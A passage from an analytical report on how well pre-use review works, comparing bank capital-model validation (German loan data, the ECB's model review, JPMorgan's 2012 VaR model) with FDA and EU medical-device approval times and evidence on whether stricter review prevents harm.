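Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, or 76% more, on the unsecured part of these loans if actual default rates had been used instead of predicted ones. They sorted the loans into four groups by predicted risk and corrected each group separately. Most of the shortfall, €24.4 billion, came from the group that looked safest, where the average prediction was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Some of that gap would appear even if the banks' errors were random, because a group chosen for its low predictions will include many borrowers whose risk the models underestimated by chance. The overall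 gap between 1.8% and 2.6% does not have this problem, so the finding that approved models understated risk is more certain than the €34.7 billion figure.

### Why approval left the incentive in place

A lower risk estimate reduced the capital a bank needed only after supervisors had approved its model, and then it did so every time the bank made a loan. For €100 million of unsecured loans in the safest-looking group, the banks' predictions implied €1.9 million of capital, while actual defaults implied €6.1 million. Supervisors checked the model in depth once, but a bank could gain from understating risk for as long as it used the model.

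The timing of the errors fits this explanation. Among loans under approved models, Behn and colleagues compared those made in the 12 months after the 2007 reform with those made in the 12 months before. The models understated defaults on the newer loans by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 and about 1 point more in 2010. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their portfolio moved to the new approach. A supervisor would easily have noticed such a fall.

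A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but its staff still chose some of the inputs. A rating can depend on a loan officer's view of a firm's managers or its competitive position, and an officer who leaves out a doubt lowers the risk estimate without changing the model. Banks with less spare capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year.

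Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and assessed them one at a time, so they often had too few defaults to prove that a particular model was biased. Behn and colleagues could pool data from all 45 banks and compare predictions with interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

The understatement could also be innocent. If several banks assess the same firm, the one with the most optimistic estimate can offer the best terms and win the loan. New loans will then tend to have overly optimistic estimates even if every bank is honest, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Behn and colleagues could not rule it out and did not accuse the banks of fraud, though they thought the higher interest rates suggested the banks knew their estimates were too optimistic. Validators could address the winner's curse by back-testing models only on loans the bank won. Deliberate understatement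 is harder to deal with because staff can move it to whatever the validators do not test.

Supervisors had approved every model the banks used to set capital, so the German data cannot show how much worse the estimates would have been without the approval requirement. They do show that approval followed by annual validation did not remove a large bias over five years.

### The European Central Bank's second look

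In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began re-inspecting capital models that banks were already using with supervisors' approval. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They took about 30 weeks on average, including 14 on site, compared with the 20 weeks that European banks in McKinsey's survey spent on the first validation of their riskiest models.

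Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies, or about 29 per investigation, and rated about 30% of them as severe. In models of lending to households and small firms, 67% of investigations found at least one severe fault in the estimates of default probability. Where inspectors also reviewed estimates of how much the bank loses after a default, they found a severe fault in 95% of cases. In portfolios with few defaults, such as loans to large companies and other banks, where banks have little data of their own, 96% of investigations found a severe fault in one estimate or the other.

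Many of the faults were simple. Banks had to average their yearly default rates over a long period, but several instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers. The ECB gives a hypothetical case in which a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%, but the pooled method gives 2.7%, because the years with low default rates have more borrowers and count for more. Some banks also counted customers who had no loan or credit line and so could hardly default. Choosing the wrong years has a bigger effect. In another ECB example, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% over 2013 to 2017, a period that leaves out the financial crisis.

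Validators can find all of these faults, but the banks' own validators had missed or accepted them. The ECB also reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models. Validation accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked proper back-tests or thresholds for failing a model, and some banks' validators were not independent enough of the rest of the bank.

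The ECB concluded that banks could go on using the models once they had made the required corrections. About three-quarters of its 253 decisions restricted a model in the meantime, for example by setting a minimum for its estimates. These restrictions, together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, raised risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models inspected. At the basic 8% requirement, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital. Banks' core capital ratios fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

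The ECB (2021) said in its press release that the banks had held more risk than they previously estimated. That is probably right, but the €275 billion total does not measure how wrong the models were. Where inspectors could not tell how far off an estimate was, they often imposed a deliberately cautious standard value. They also chose the largest credit models and those they already had doubts about, so an average model may have had fewer faults. Some findings arose because national supervisors had read the same rules differently. The total is also lower than it would otherwise be, because some banks improved or withdrew their models before the inspectors arrived and because it leaves out the effect of most of the repairs that the ECB ordered.

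The inspections show what earlier reviews let through, but not how many bad models those reviews stopped. Models that a bank or national supervisor had rejected were not in use, so the ECB did not inspect them. A researcher therefore cannot calculate s from the 5,800 findings. The ECB also judged models against the rules and did not report whether those with severe faults later produced larger losses.

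### A gate that failed at JPMorgan

In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The press called one of them the "London Whale" for the size of his positions. The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The bank capped the office's value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in every hundred.

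The main public account of the case is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Analysts in the office had complained that the existing VaR model overstated risk, according to passages reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). The office hurriedly adopted a new model in late January 2012, while it was over both its own VaR limit and the limit for the whole bank. JPMorgan should have got approval from its regulator, the OCC, but did not. The new model halved the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk.

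JPMorgan's own task force blamed operational errors in the new model for hiding the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The error halved the measured market movements, which lowered the VaR.

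The bank's independent reviewers examined this model before it went into use and considered its manual spreadsheets prone to error. They approved it anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but nobody checked that it had. The task force found that pressure from the office may have led the reviewers to hurry and overlook such problems. The approval came less than a year after the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, which called for reviewers who could get a model changed.

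A validator who recalculated a few rows of the spreadsheet would have caught the error. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months might have led reviewers to ask why the reported risk had halved when the positions had not. The reviewers had methods they could use, but the people who wanted the model were over their limit and needed a lower number quickly. Reviewers most need the power to refuse a model when the people asking for it are in that position.

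But better validation might not have prevented the loss. The office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. According to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks in Big Trades*, another of the bank's risk measures projected in February that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, almost exactly what they did lose, and a senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". Managers who ignored that figure might also have ignored a correct VaR. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012, when it disclosed the losses.

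### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Outside supervisors may help counter the pressure that people who want a model can put on internal reviewers. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied whether banks that receive more attention from supervisors are safer. A simple comparison can't answer this, because supervisors spend most of their time on large and risky banks.

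Hirtle and colleagues estimated the effect of closer supervision by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each of the twelve districts, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that is among the largest in its district therefore tends to get more attention than a very similar bank that is not among the largest in its own. The researchers matched such pairs and attributed the remaining differences between them to closer supervision.

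The more closely supervised banks had 15% to 25% lower shares of problem loans. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings, which the economists considered as protective as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The benefit was larger in downturns. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable, and their loans and assets did not grow significantly more slowly.

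The estimated cost of close supervision changed slightly between versions of the paper. In a blog post about an early version, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that shareholders of the closely supervised banks earned lower returns, in proportion to the lower risk. In the 2019 revision they found no meaningful difference in stock returns. The cost looks modest in both versions, although most of the earlier studies they cite found that tougher examiners slow lending. All three work for a supervisor, which has an interest in the answer, but their design is careful and the *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2020.

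This is only indirect evidence about model validation. Supervisory attention includes meetings, examinations, and reviews of loans, governance and models, and Hirtle and colleagues could not say which of these lowered risk. One explanation they suggest is that supervisors give a bank's own risk managers more weight in internal arguments. If so, supervisors might also strengthen model validators, who needed more influence at JPMorgan. But the economists compared more supervision with less among banks under the same rules, and did not test the effect of requiring banks to validate models before use. Normal growth in lending is also weak evidence on whether new models were delayed.

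### The missing record of losses

No public dataset appears to allow the obvious test, which is to compare losses from model errors at banks, or in periods, with more and less validation. Banks report operational losses to supervisors in standard categories, but the Basel rules list the misuse of a model as only one example in a wide class of processing errors that also includes missed deadlines and mistyped data. A loss from a bad credit model usually shows up as ordinary bad loans. Cases like JPMorgan's become public because the loss was huge, and a list of them doesn't show how many bad models validators stopped.

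Recent research has not filled this gap. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, reviewed the evidence on capital models and concluded that large banks often used their freedom in modelling to hold less capital. They favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which a bank cannot lower by adjusting a model. Regulators have moved partly in that direction with the final Basel III standards, which limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital below what the standard approach requires. The standards also bar banks from modelling some of the hardest estimates, including losses on certain loans with few defaults. These rules limit the damage from a bad capital model that passes review, but they don't cover the many other models a bank uses, such as those that price loans or detect money laundering.

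Banks could estimate s, the share of model faults that validators catch before launch, by recording whether validators found each fault before launch or someone found it later. If validators found 40 faults before launch and another 10 were discovered in use, the validators caught at most 80%, since some faults may never be found.

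## How long medical devices wait for approval, and why

Researchers can trace the FDA's device approvals back to the 1970s, so they can measure how long devices waited and look for the reasons. Banks, by contrast, do not publish their validation dates. The European evidence on devices is weaker because private notified bodies certify them there and the published waiting times come from surveys of manufacturers.

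### The American routes

Companies can sell most Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, without prior review, but Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance and Class III devices need premarket approval.

A device's approval route depends on its novelty as well as its risk. The maker of an entirely new type of device cannot use the 510(k) route, because nothing similar is on the market. US law puts such a device in Class III unless the FDA agrees to move it to a lower class through a route called De Novo.

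Few medical devices in the US go through premarket approval. Svempe (2024), in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, cites figures for 2015 to 2020 that average 38 premarket approvals and 2,982 clearances through the 510(k) route a year, so premarket approvals made up about one in eighty of the combined total.

A table in *From “academic success” to “commercial success”* (2025) lists review times of 6 to 12 months for the 510(k) route and 12 to 18 months for devices in the FDA's Breakthrough programme, which prioritises devices for serious conditions. These are round figures to help innovators plan.

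For the riskiest devices, the clinical trial can take longer than the review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 priority-review devices that the FDA approved between 2006 and August 2013. The main trial took a median of three years, ranging from three months to about seven years. The FDA's requirements don't account for all of that time, since doctors and insurers would want some evidence even without them.

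Costs are harder to establish than approval times. In the 2010 survey by Makower and co-authors, the average total cost of bringing a device to market was about $31 million for the 510(k) route, including $24 million for FDA-related activities, and about $94 million for a high-risk device. The respondents were mostly early-stage firms reporting their own costs, but researchers have still relied on the survey.

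### The first device of its kind

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Harvard Business School economist Ariel Dora Stern studied waiting times using data on FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. Stern matched the data with financial and ownership information about the firms, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

The FDA gives each type of device a product code. Stern compared the approval time of the first device under a new code, the pioneer, with that of the first follow-on device under the same code. Pioneers spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in approval, which implies that they waited about 28 months and followers about 21.

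Stern compared devices within the same category, such as heart valves with other heart valves. This avoids a common source of bias, since riskier products get stricter review. But the data include only devices that won approval. If pioneers were more likely than followers to give up during a slow review, the true gap is larger than 34%.

Earlier studies had found the opposite pattern in drugs, where the first product had an advantage. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern's explanation is that drugs are fairly similar to one another and the FDA has regulated them for decades, while devices vary much more and have a shorter regulatory history.

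Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015), a reprinted trade article about the working paper, gives the figures behind this estimate. Stern took the total cost of $94 million from Makower's survey and assumed that investors could have earned 11.5% a year elsewhere. At that rate, tying up $94 million for another 7.2 months costs about $6.7 million.

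The 7% loss depends only on the length of the delay and the rate of return, so an error in the survey's estimate of development cost would not change it. If the true cost were $47 million, the loss in dollars would be half as large but still 7%. A lower assumed return would reduce the percentage, to about 3% at 5% a year. The calculation overstates the loss by treating all the money as already spent when the wait begins, but it leaves out the sales and health benefits that the delay postpones.

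Stern put the loss from the delay at 7% of a device's expected lifetime revenue in a talk summarised by Smith School of Business, and at 8% in an early version presented under the same title (Stern, 2014). The delay also equalled 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, which implies that this period lasts three to four years.

### Unclear requirements or new technology

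The first company to seek approval for a new type of device might wait longer because reviewers do not understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what evidence the company should submit. A regulator can address the second problem by publishing its requirements, but it can do little about the first except learn about the technology.

Implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, help to separate the two explanations. The FDA approved the first one in 1983. From 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code, and these still took longer to approve, although reviewers had handled defibrillators for fifteen years. Across the whole sample, Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was. But if the FDA creates a new code when a modification raises new questions, these devices may have been less familiar to reviewers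 than they looked.

Stern also studied guidance documents, in which the FDA sets out what an application for a given type of device should contain and how reviewers will judge it. In 2002, makers first applied for approval of drug-eluting stents, tiny tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug. The FDA published its criteria only in 2008, after five such stents had entered review and four had passed. Across nine types of device with guidance, Stern found that later applicants' approval times fell by 6.1 months, or 41%. According to FDAnews, the reduction was about 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for other stents in blood vessels, 4.9 for catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue and 2.8 for heart valves.

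The FDA has usually seen several devices of a type by the time it writes guidance, and that experience might have shortened reviews anyway. Modified defibrillators were delayed despite long experience with the device, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The 41% also has a different base from the 34%. If 6.1 months is 41% of the original wait, that wait was about 15 months, well below the 21 months for followers in the other comparison. The guidance estimate therefore does not show that clear requirements would eliminate the pioneer's delay.

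If Stern is right, part of the wait does nothing to catch defects. Guidance would reduce T, the adoption delay in the break-even rule, without changing s, the share of defects that review catches. But the firms that most need guidance apply before the FDA has seen enough devices to write it. Stern recommended that the FDA publish guidance sooner and meet firms early in development to agree on standards.

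### Who gives up pioneering

Small firms are less likely to be first in a new device market. In the 2014 version of the paper, Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. FDAnews reported that small firms made up 6.9% to 17.2% of device pioneers, depending on the definition, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% of pioneers in pharmaceuticals.

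The pattern fits the idea that a seven-month delay hurts a firm with little cash more than a large one, but does not prove it. Small firms may also struggle to pay for the trials that a new type of device needs, and Stern could see which firms entered as pioneers but not which considered it and decided to wait. Drug trials are expensive too, yet small firms often pioneer new drugs, which suggests that trial costs may not be the only reason.

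If review discourages pioneers, relaxing it should lead to more new technology. Rogers found that this happened when the FDA moved established device types to a lower risk class, and severe adverse events did not rise.

### Europe raises the bar

For years Europe was an easier market for device makers than the United States. In Makower's survey, as reported by Svempe, 75% of firms rated their regulatory experience in the European Union as excellent or very good, while 16% gave the FDA those ratings. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of its device rules, European patients got some complex devices several years before Americans did, though sometimes on limited evidence.

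The French company Poly Implant Prothèse harmed thousands of women by filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the material its notified body had approved. After this scandal, the European Union adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and applied it from May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The regulation requires stronger clinical evidence and closer monitoring after sale, and it moves many products, including much medical software, into higher risk classes.

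The regulation also restricted a common way for makers to avoid running their own trials, which is to show that a device is equivalent to one that another company has already studied. For a Class III device, the maker now needs a contract that gives it continuing access to the other company's technical documentation, and few companies would sign such a contract with a competitor.

These changes gave notified bodies more work per device and more devices to check. Notified bodies also had to replace the certificates of products already on sale. At first, too few of them were authorised under the new rules. By October 2025, 51 were authorised, and the Commission's evaluators judged that capacity had returned to roughly its old level. To prevent shortages, the European Union extended the deadlines for existing products to December 2027 for the riskiest devices and December 2028 for most others.

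### Nineteen to twenty-two months

The main figures for certification times come from a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association. Medical devices took an average of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. In vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood and come under a related regulation, took an average of 17 to 19 months. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) describes the medical device figure as both an average and a median, but the survey reported it as an average.

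Much of that time passed outside the technical review. For a large company's technical file, the median wait before the review started was 6 months, the review took 13.7 months, and the certificate arrived about 4 months after a positive recommendation. Smaller companies waited 3 months for the review to start and then spent 14.3 months in it. Taken at face value, the large-company figures add up to about 24 months, of which about 10 went on queueing and paperwork. That sum is higher than the survey's own total. Medians do not add up exactly, and the totals cover partly different companies, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely on any single figure.

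Participation was voluntary, and companies with a bad experience had more reason to answer. The association was also campaigning for reform. But manufacturers know when they applied and when their certificates came, so these dates are more reliable than their opinions about the regulation or their forecasts of cost.

There is good evidence that waits grew longer after 2021, but nobody has isolated how much of the increase the new regulation's stricter requirements caused. Svempe reports an earlier MedTech Europe statement that certification times had doubled to 13 to 18 months, which implies about 7 to 9 months under the old rules. The Commission's evaluators did not try to estimate what would have happened without the regulation, because they lacked consistent data from before it and because the pandemic had disrupted audits and trials in the same years.

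A device already on sale in Europe can stay on sale until the extended deadline if its maker met the conditions, so a two-year certification need not interrupt its use. A new device cannot reach European patients until it is certified, and it competes with older products for reviewers' time.

### Launching elsewhere first

In several surveys, manufacturers have said they now prefer to launch outside the European Union. Azamatov and colleagues describe a 2026 survey by McDermott, Folan and Stafylas in which European manufacturers of all sizes reported increasingly seeking their first approval and launch abroad. BCG's *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU* describes a survey of more than 100 senior executives, conducted with UCLA Biodesign, that found the same shift from Europe toward the United States.

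The Medical Device Regulation alone is unlikely to explain the BCG survey's results, because the survey covered 105 successful registrations between 2010 and 2021 and the regulation applied only from May 2021. Companies may have moved early because they expected stricter rules, or because the FDA had become easier to deal with. The survey also left out products that failed to win registration.

Other figures in the debate are forecasts, which show that people in the industry were worried but do not measure money spent or products lost. In a survey by Climedo Health, which sells software for clinical studies, 44% of respondents expected the regulation to add costs of about 5% of their annual turnover, and another 44% expected 1% to 5%. A European doctors' association warned that up to 75% of devices in some countries were at risk of becoming unavailable. Svempe cites both the survey and the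 warning.

Market growth is no better as a measure. Azamatov and colleagues found that sales of implants, which face the strictest review, were growing by 4% to 8% a year, while sales of digital health products and wearables, which mostly face little or no review, were growing by 15% to 20%. They withdrew their earlier claim that the most heavily regulated segments grew fastest. But these figures do not show that review slows growth either, because small, young markets tend to grow faster in percentage terms whatever the rules.

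A direct measure would compare the dates on which the same device went on sale in Europe and the United States, before and after 2021. Researchers may be able to collect such dates for newer devices from EUDAMED, the European Union's device database, which manufacturers have had to use since 28 May 2026. This comparison would still miss devices whose makers never applied in Europe.

### Patents and lost development effort

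Certification also shortens the time a device can be sold under patent, because a patent's term runs from the date of filing. If a maker launches a hypothetical device eight years after filing, 12 of the usual 20 years remain, and another year of certification would reduce that by about 8%. In the European Union, drug makers can recover some of the lost time through a supplementary protection certificate, which extends protection after the patent expires, but device makers cannot.

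Peters (2026), in *Regulatory Delays and Patent Term Erosion in Medical Device Innovation*, modelled how losing patent time to regulatory delays affects how much development firms do. The firm in the model chooses how much effort to put into devices for Europe and for the United States, and clinical evidence gathered for one market is partly useful in the other. Peters then added a three-year patent extension for Class III devices in Europe. This raised development effort by 13.46% when the model included only the European market, and total effort by 5.6% when it included both. The second increase was smaller because the United States already extends device patents and firms plan for both markets together.

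The 13.46% is the predicted gain from an extension that does not exist, so people who cite it as the development that Europe has lost are misreading it. Nobody has compared the prediction with what firms spend on research. Peters reports a narrow range around it, 12.8% to 14.1%, but that range cannot account for the possibility that the model is wrong. The extension would also make patients and hospitals wait longer for cheaper competing products, and in the model, lengthening it past a certain point does more harm than good.

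### The repairs of 2025 and 2026

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to revise the Medical Device Regulation. The proposal would write time limits for certification into the regulation and create priority review for breakthrough devices and orphan devices (those that serve small groups of patients), but it contains no patent extension. It would also move some software into lower risk classes and let certain older orphan devices stay on sale past the current deadlines, according to Arnold & Porter's *The EU Medical Device Shake-Up* (2026).

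As of November 2026 the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council. Lawmakers had already rejected the Commission's plan to exempt medical devices from most of the high-risk requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act. They kept AI-enabled devices under both the Act and the medical device rules, but postponed the AI obligations to August 2028.

The Commission made other changes without waiting for that vote. In June 2026 it widened the exemptions for well-established technologies, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly July 2026* (2026). In May 2026 it adopted binding time limits for notified bodies in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), which applies from 25 February 2027. The table compares these limits with the medians from the 2024 survey, but the survey and the law define the stages differently, so they do not match exactly.

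| Stage | Time limit | Times the clock can stop | Median in 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application review and contract | 30 days | 1 | 3 to 6 months |
| Audit of the maker's quality system | 120 days | 4 | about 10 months (large firms) |
| Review of the technical file | 90 days | 4 | about 14 months |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 1 | about 4 months |

Notified bodies will normally run the audit and the file review side by side, so the limits add up to 170 days. Actual waits will be longer because the clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, and the regulation does not cap the length of each stop. If a notified body uses all four stops during the audit and the manufacturer takes 45 days to answer each time, the total is 350 days. The clock also stops while the notified body waits for an expert panel or the European Medicines Agency. The FDA also leaves out stopped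 time when it counts its 90 days, so a manufacturer planning a launch needs the calendar total.

The limits will also exclude most of the backlog, because they do not apply where the manufacturer and the notified body signed their agreement before 25 February 2027, and makers of older devices had to sign by September 2024 to benefit from the extended deadlines. Notified bodies will therefore handle new applications under a time limit alongside thousands of older ones without one. They may give new devices priority, which would help innovation but could leave older products short of time before their 2027 and 2028 deadlines. They may also take longer to accept an application as complete, since the 30 days start only then, which would shift the delay to a stage with no time limit. The regulation itself sets no penalty for lateness, and a notified body that exceeds the limit must still reach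 a decision.

From 2028, notified bodies must publish yearly reports on how long certification took and the median total fee. These will be the first figures on European certification that do not depend on manufacturers' answers, although the fee leaves out the cost of trials and staff. The first reports, due by 30 April 2028, will cover only certifications that finished in 2027 under agreements signed after 25 May of that year, so every case in them will have taken about seven months or less. Slower cases will appear in later reports. Readers who compare the first reports with the 19 to 22 months in the industry survey could therefore attribute the difference to the time limits when it comes from the reporting dates.

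## Whether stricter or slower medical review prevents harm

Before the European Union tightened its rules in 2021, new high-risk devices usually went on sale in Europe well before the FDA allowed them in the United States. If the longer American wait catches defects, devices sold first in Europe should have had more problems than devices sold first in the United States. Researchers have tested this for a mixed group of devices and, in much more detail, for coronary stents, which are used in heart arteries.

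### Devices launched first in Europe

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. They searched regulators' databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016, and found them for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for time, medical field, approval route and company size, they estimated that the Europe-first devices had 2.9 times the risk of the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide partly because so few US-first devices had an alert or recall.

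Device makers chose where to launch first, which probably put riskier devices in the Europe-first group. For devices approved in both places, the median gap between approvals was one month if the device took the 510(k) route and 36.3 months if it needed a new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. A company with a risky implant therefore had the most to gain by starting in Europe. Adjusting for the approval route removes only some of this bias, because 103 of the 232 Europe-first devices had no FDA approval and two devices on the same route can carry very different risks.

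Incomplete European records may bias the results in the opposite direction. The 2012 review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a British study in which researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 devices with safety alerts for details, and only four supplied them. Manufacturers' safety notices in Britain rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so the early records probably missed most problems. Hwang and colleagues may therefore have undercounted failures among devices sold only in Europe.

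There was less evidence before 2016. The 2012 review found one direct comparison of European and American recalls, a consultancy report that was not peer-reviewed and that the American device industry's trade association had paid for. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) describes BCG reports that found no difference in recalls for devices sold in both markets. The FDA responded by citing 12 devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the FDA judged that the other eight would not have met its standard for effectiveness. Because the FDA chose these examples itself, they can show that its review stops some bad devices, but not how many good ones it also stops.

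Comparing approval routes within the United States is even less informative. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, reviewed 28,556 devices. Those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the risk of recall of devices with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the risk of a high-risk recall. The gap is probably because the devices with premarket approval were more dangerous to begin with. Differences in risk also distort Hwang's comparison between countries, but less.

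### How long a stent trial should last

Recalls miss devices that work, but less well than doctors expected. A stent may never be recalled even if 10% of its patients need a repeat procedure, compared with 5% for another stent. Grennan and Town studied this kind of shortfall in coronary stents, using monthly purchases from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Regulators in both regions checked stents for basic safety, but the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, normally from a large randomised trial. The comparison therefore measures the value of that extra evidence, not the effect of abolishing safety checks.

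Before entering the American market, a stent had typically been through two trials with 1,313 patients over 28 months, compared with one trial with 280 patients over 19 months before entering Europe. But European doctors had 39 stents to choose from, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier on average, and drug-eluting stents, the more advanced type, arrived 17 months earlier.

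High-risk medical devices commonly launched in Europe with little published evidence. CORE-MD's *Lack of published evidence for high-risk medical devices in Europe* describes a review of 308 trials reported between 2000 and 2021. None of the devices had a published randomised trial by its European launch, and for 30% the reviewers found no published report from before or after launch.

Grennan and Town compared stents on sale in Europe that were going through American trials at the same time with stents that were not. European hospitals' use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier as the trials went on. Their use of the other stents did neither, although doctors had been about equally unsure of both groups at launch. Doctors evidently learned something from the trials. Ordinary use produced no learning that Grennan and Town could measure, probably because nobody systematically recorded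 which stent each patient received and how the patient did afterwards.

Of the stents that European hospitals implanted, 23% were products that never reached the United States, and researchers had published a trial for only a fifth of those products. Hwang's statement to TCTMD that European doctors hardly used devices approved before a trial therefore goes further than the stent data support.

To find the best length for a trial, Grennan and Town built a model of how doctors learn. It measures information as precision, which is one divided by the variance of doctors' beliefs about a stent's quality. Doctors start with a precision of about 10.4 from knowing how much stents vary in general. The trials required in Europe add 18.8, and each further month of an American-style trial adds 1.6. After T extra months, the remaining uncertainty (the standard deviation) is

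1 / √(10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T)

Uncertainty is 0.19 at the European minimum, 0.14 after 12 more months and 0.12 after 24 more, so the first extra year reduces it by nearly twice as much as the second. The table shows the model's estimates of how testing affects patients who have had the heart scan that precedes a stent, if prices and the range of stents stay the same. The dollar figures assume that a stent procedure is worth $5,000.

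| Testing before sale | Share of patients who get a stent | Loss per stent from misjudged quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European rules | 24.0% | $560 |
| European rules plus 6 months | 26.4% | $429 |
| European rules plus 12 months | 27.9% | $348 |
| European rules plus 18 months | 29.0% | $292 |
| European rules plus 24 months | 29.7% | $252 |

But each extra month delays patients' access to every new stent by a month and costs the maker about $1.6 million, a figure from Makower's industry survey, so some makers will give up. Grennan and Town therefore compared a case in which every stent still reaches the market with one in which companies drop any stent whose expected profit would not cover the trial. With 12 extra months, 76 new stents enter over ten years in the first case and 32 in the second. Patients lose less than that drop would imply, because the first stents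 to disappear are mostly the weaker ones.

Grennan and Town estimated that the combined benefit to patients, hospitals and makers peaked when stent trials ran 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required. At that length, the benefit was 3.9% to 6.3% higher than under those rules. The American requirement delayed drug-eluting stents by 17 months, which is about the best length, and stents in general by 10 months, which is somewhat short of it. With standard errors of two to four months, Grennan and Town could not distinguish American policy from the best one.

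Europe's gap shrinks once the model includes what European doctors learned from American trials. The best extra length is then 6 to 13 months, and the gain is only 1.0% to 2.7%, with the lower figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the United States cut its requirements to the European level, the benefit in Europe would fall by 6.4%. Europe could keep its rules light partly because American rules made companies pay for the trials.

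These estimates depend heavily on how uncertain new products are. If stents varied half as much in quality, the best extra trial would last a month at most, and if they varied twice as much, 18 or 19 months. The short trial for less variable products fits Rogers's finding that severe adverse events did not rise when the FDA relaxed review of established device types. Trials would also be worth less if they cost five times as much, because too many makers would drop out. Makower's respondents may have overstated their costs, but cheaper trials would leave the best length at 16 to 17 months. A more serious gap is that Grennan and Town did not count devices that trial costs kept companies from developing.

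In a post for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town called Europe's tougher clinical requirements a step in the right direction, at least for stents. Their model supports longer trials, but not the 19 to 22 months that manufacturers reported waiting for certificates, because a month in a notified body's queue delays a stent as much as a month of trial but gives doctors no new information.

They also estimated an extreme case in which doctors learn as much after launch as they do from trials, at no cost. The total benefit would rise by 15% to 18%, and trials beyond the European minimum would be unnecessary. Real hospital records would be less informative than trials, because doctors choose stents to suit their patients, while trials assign them at random.

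### Drug approvals just before a deadline

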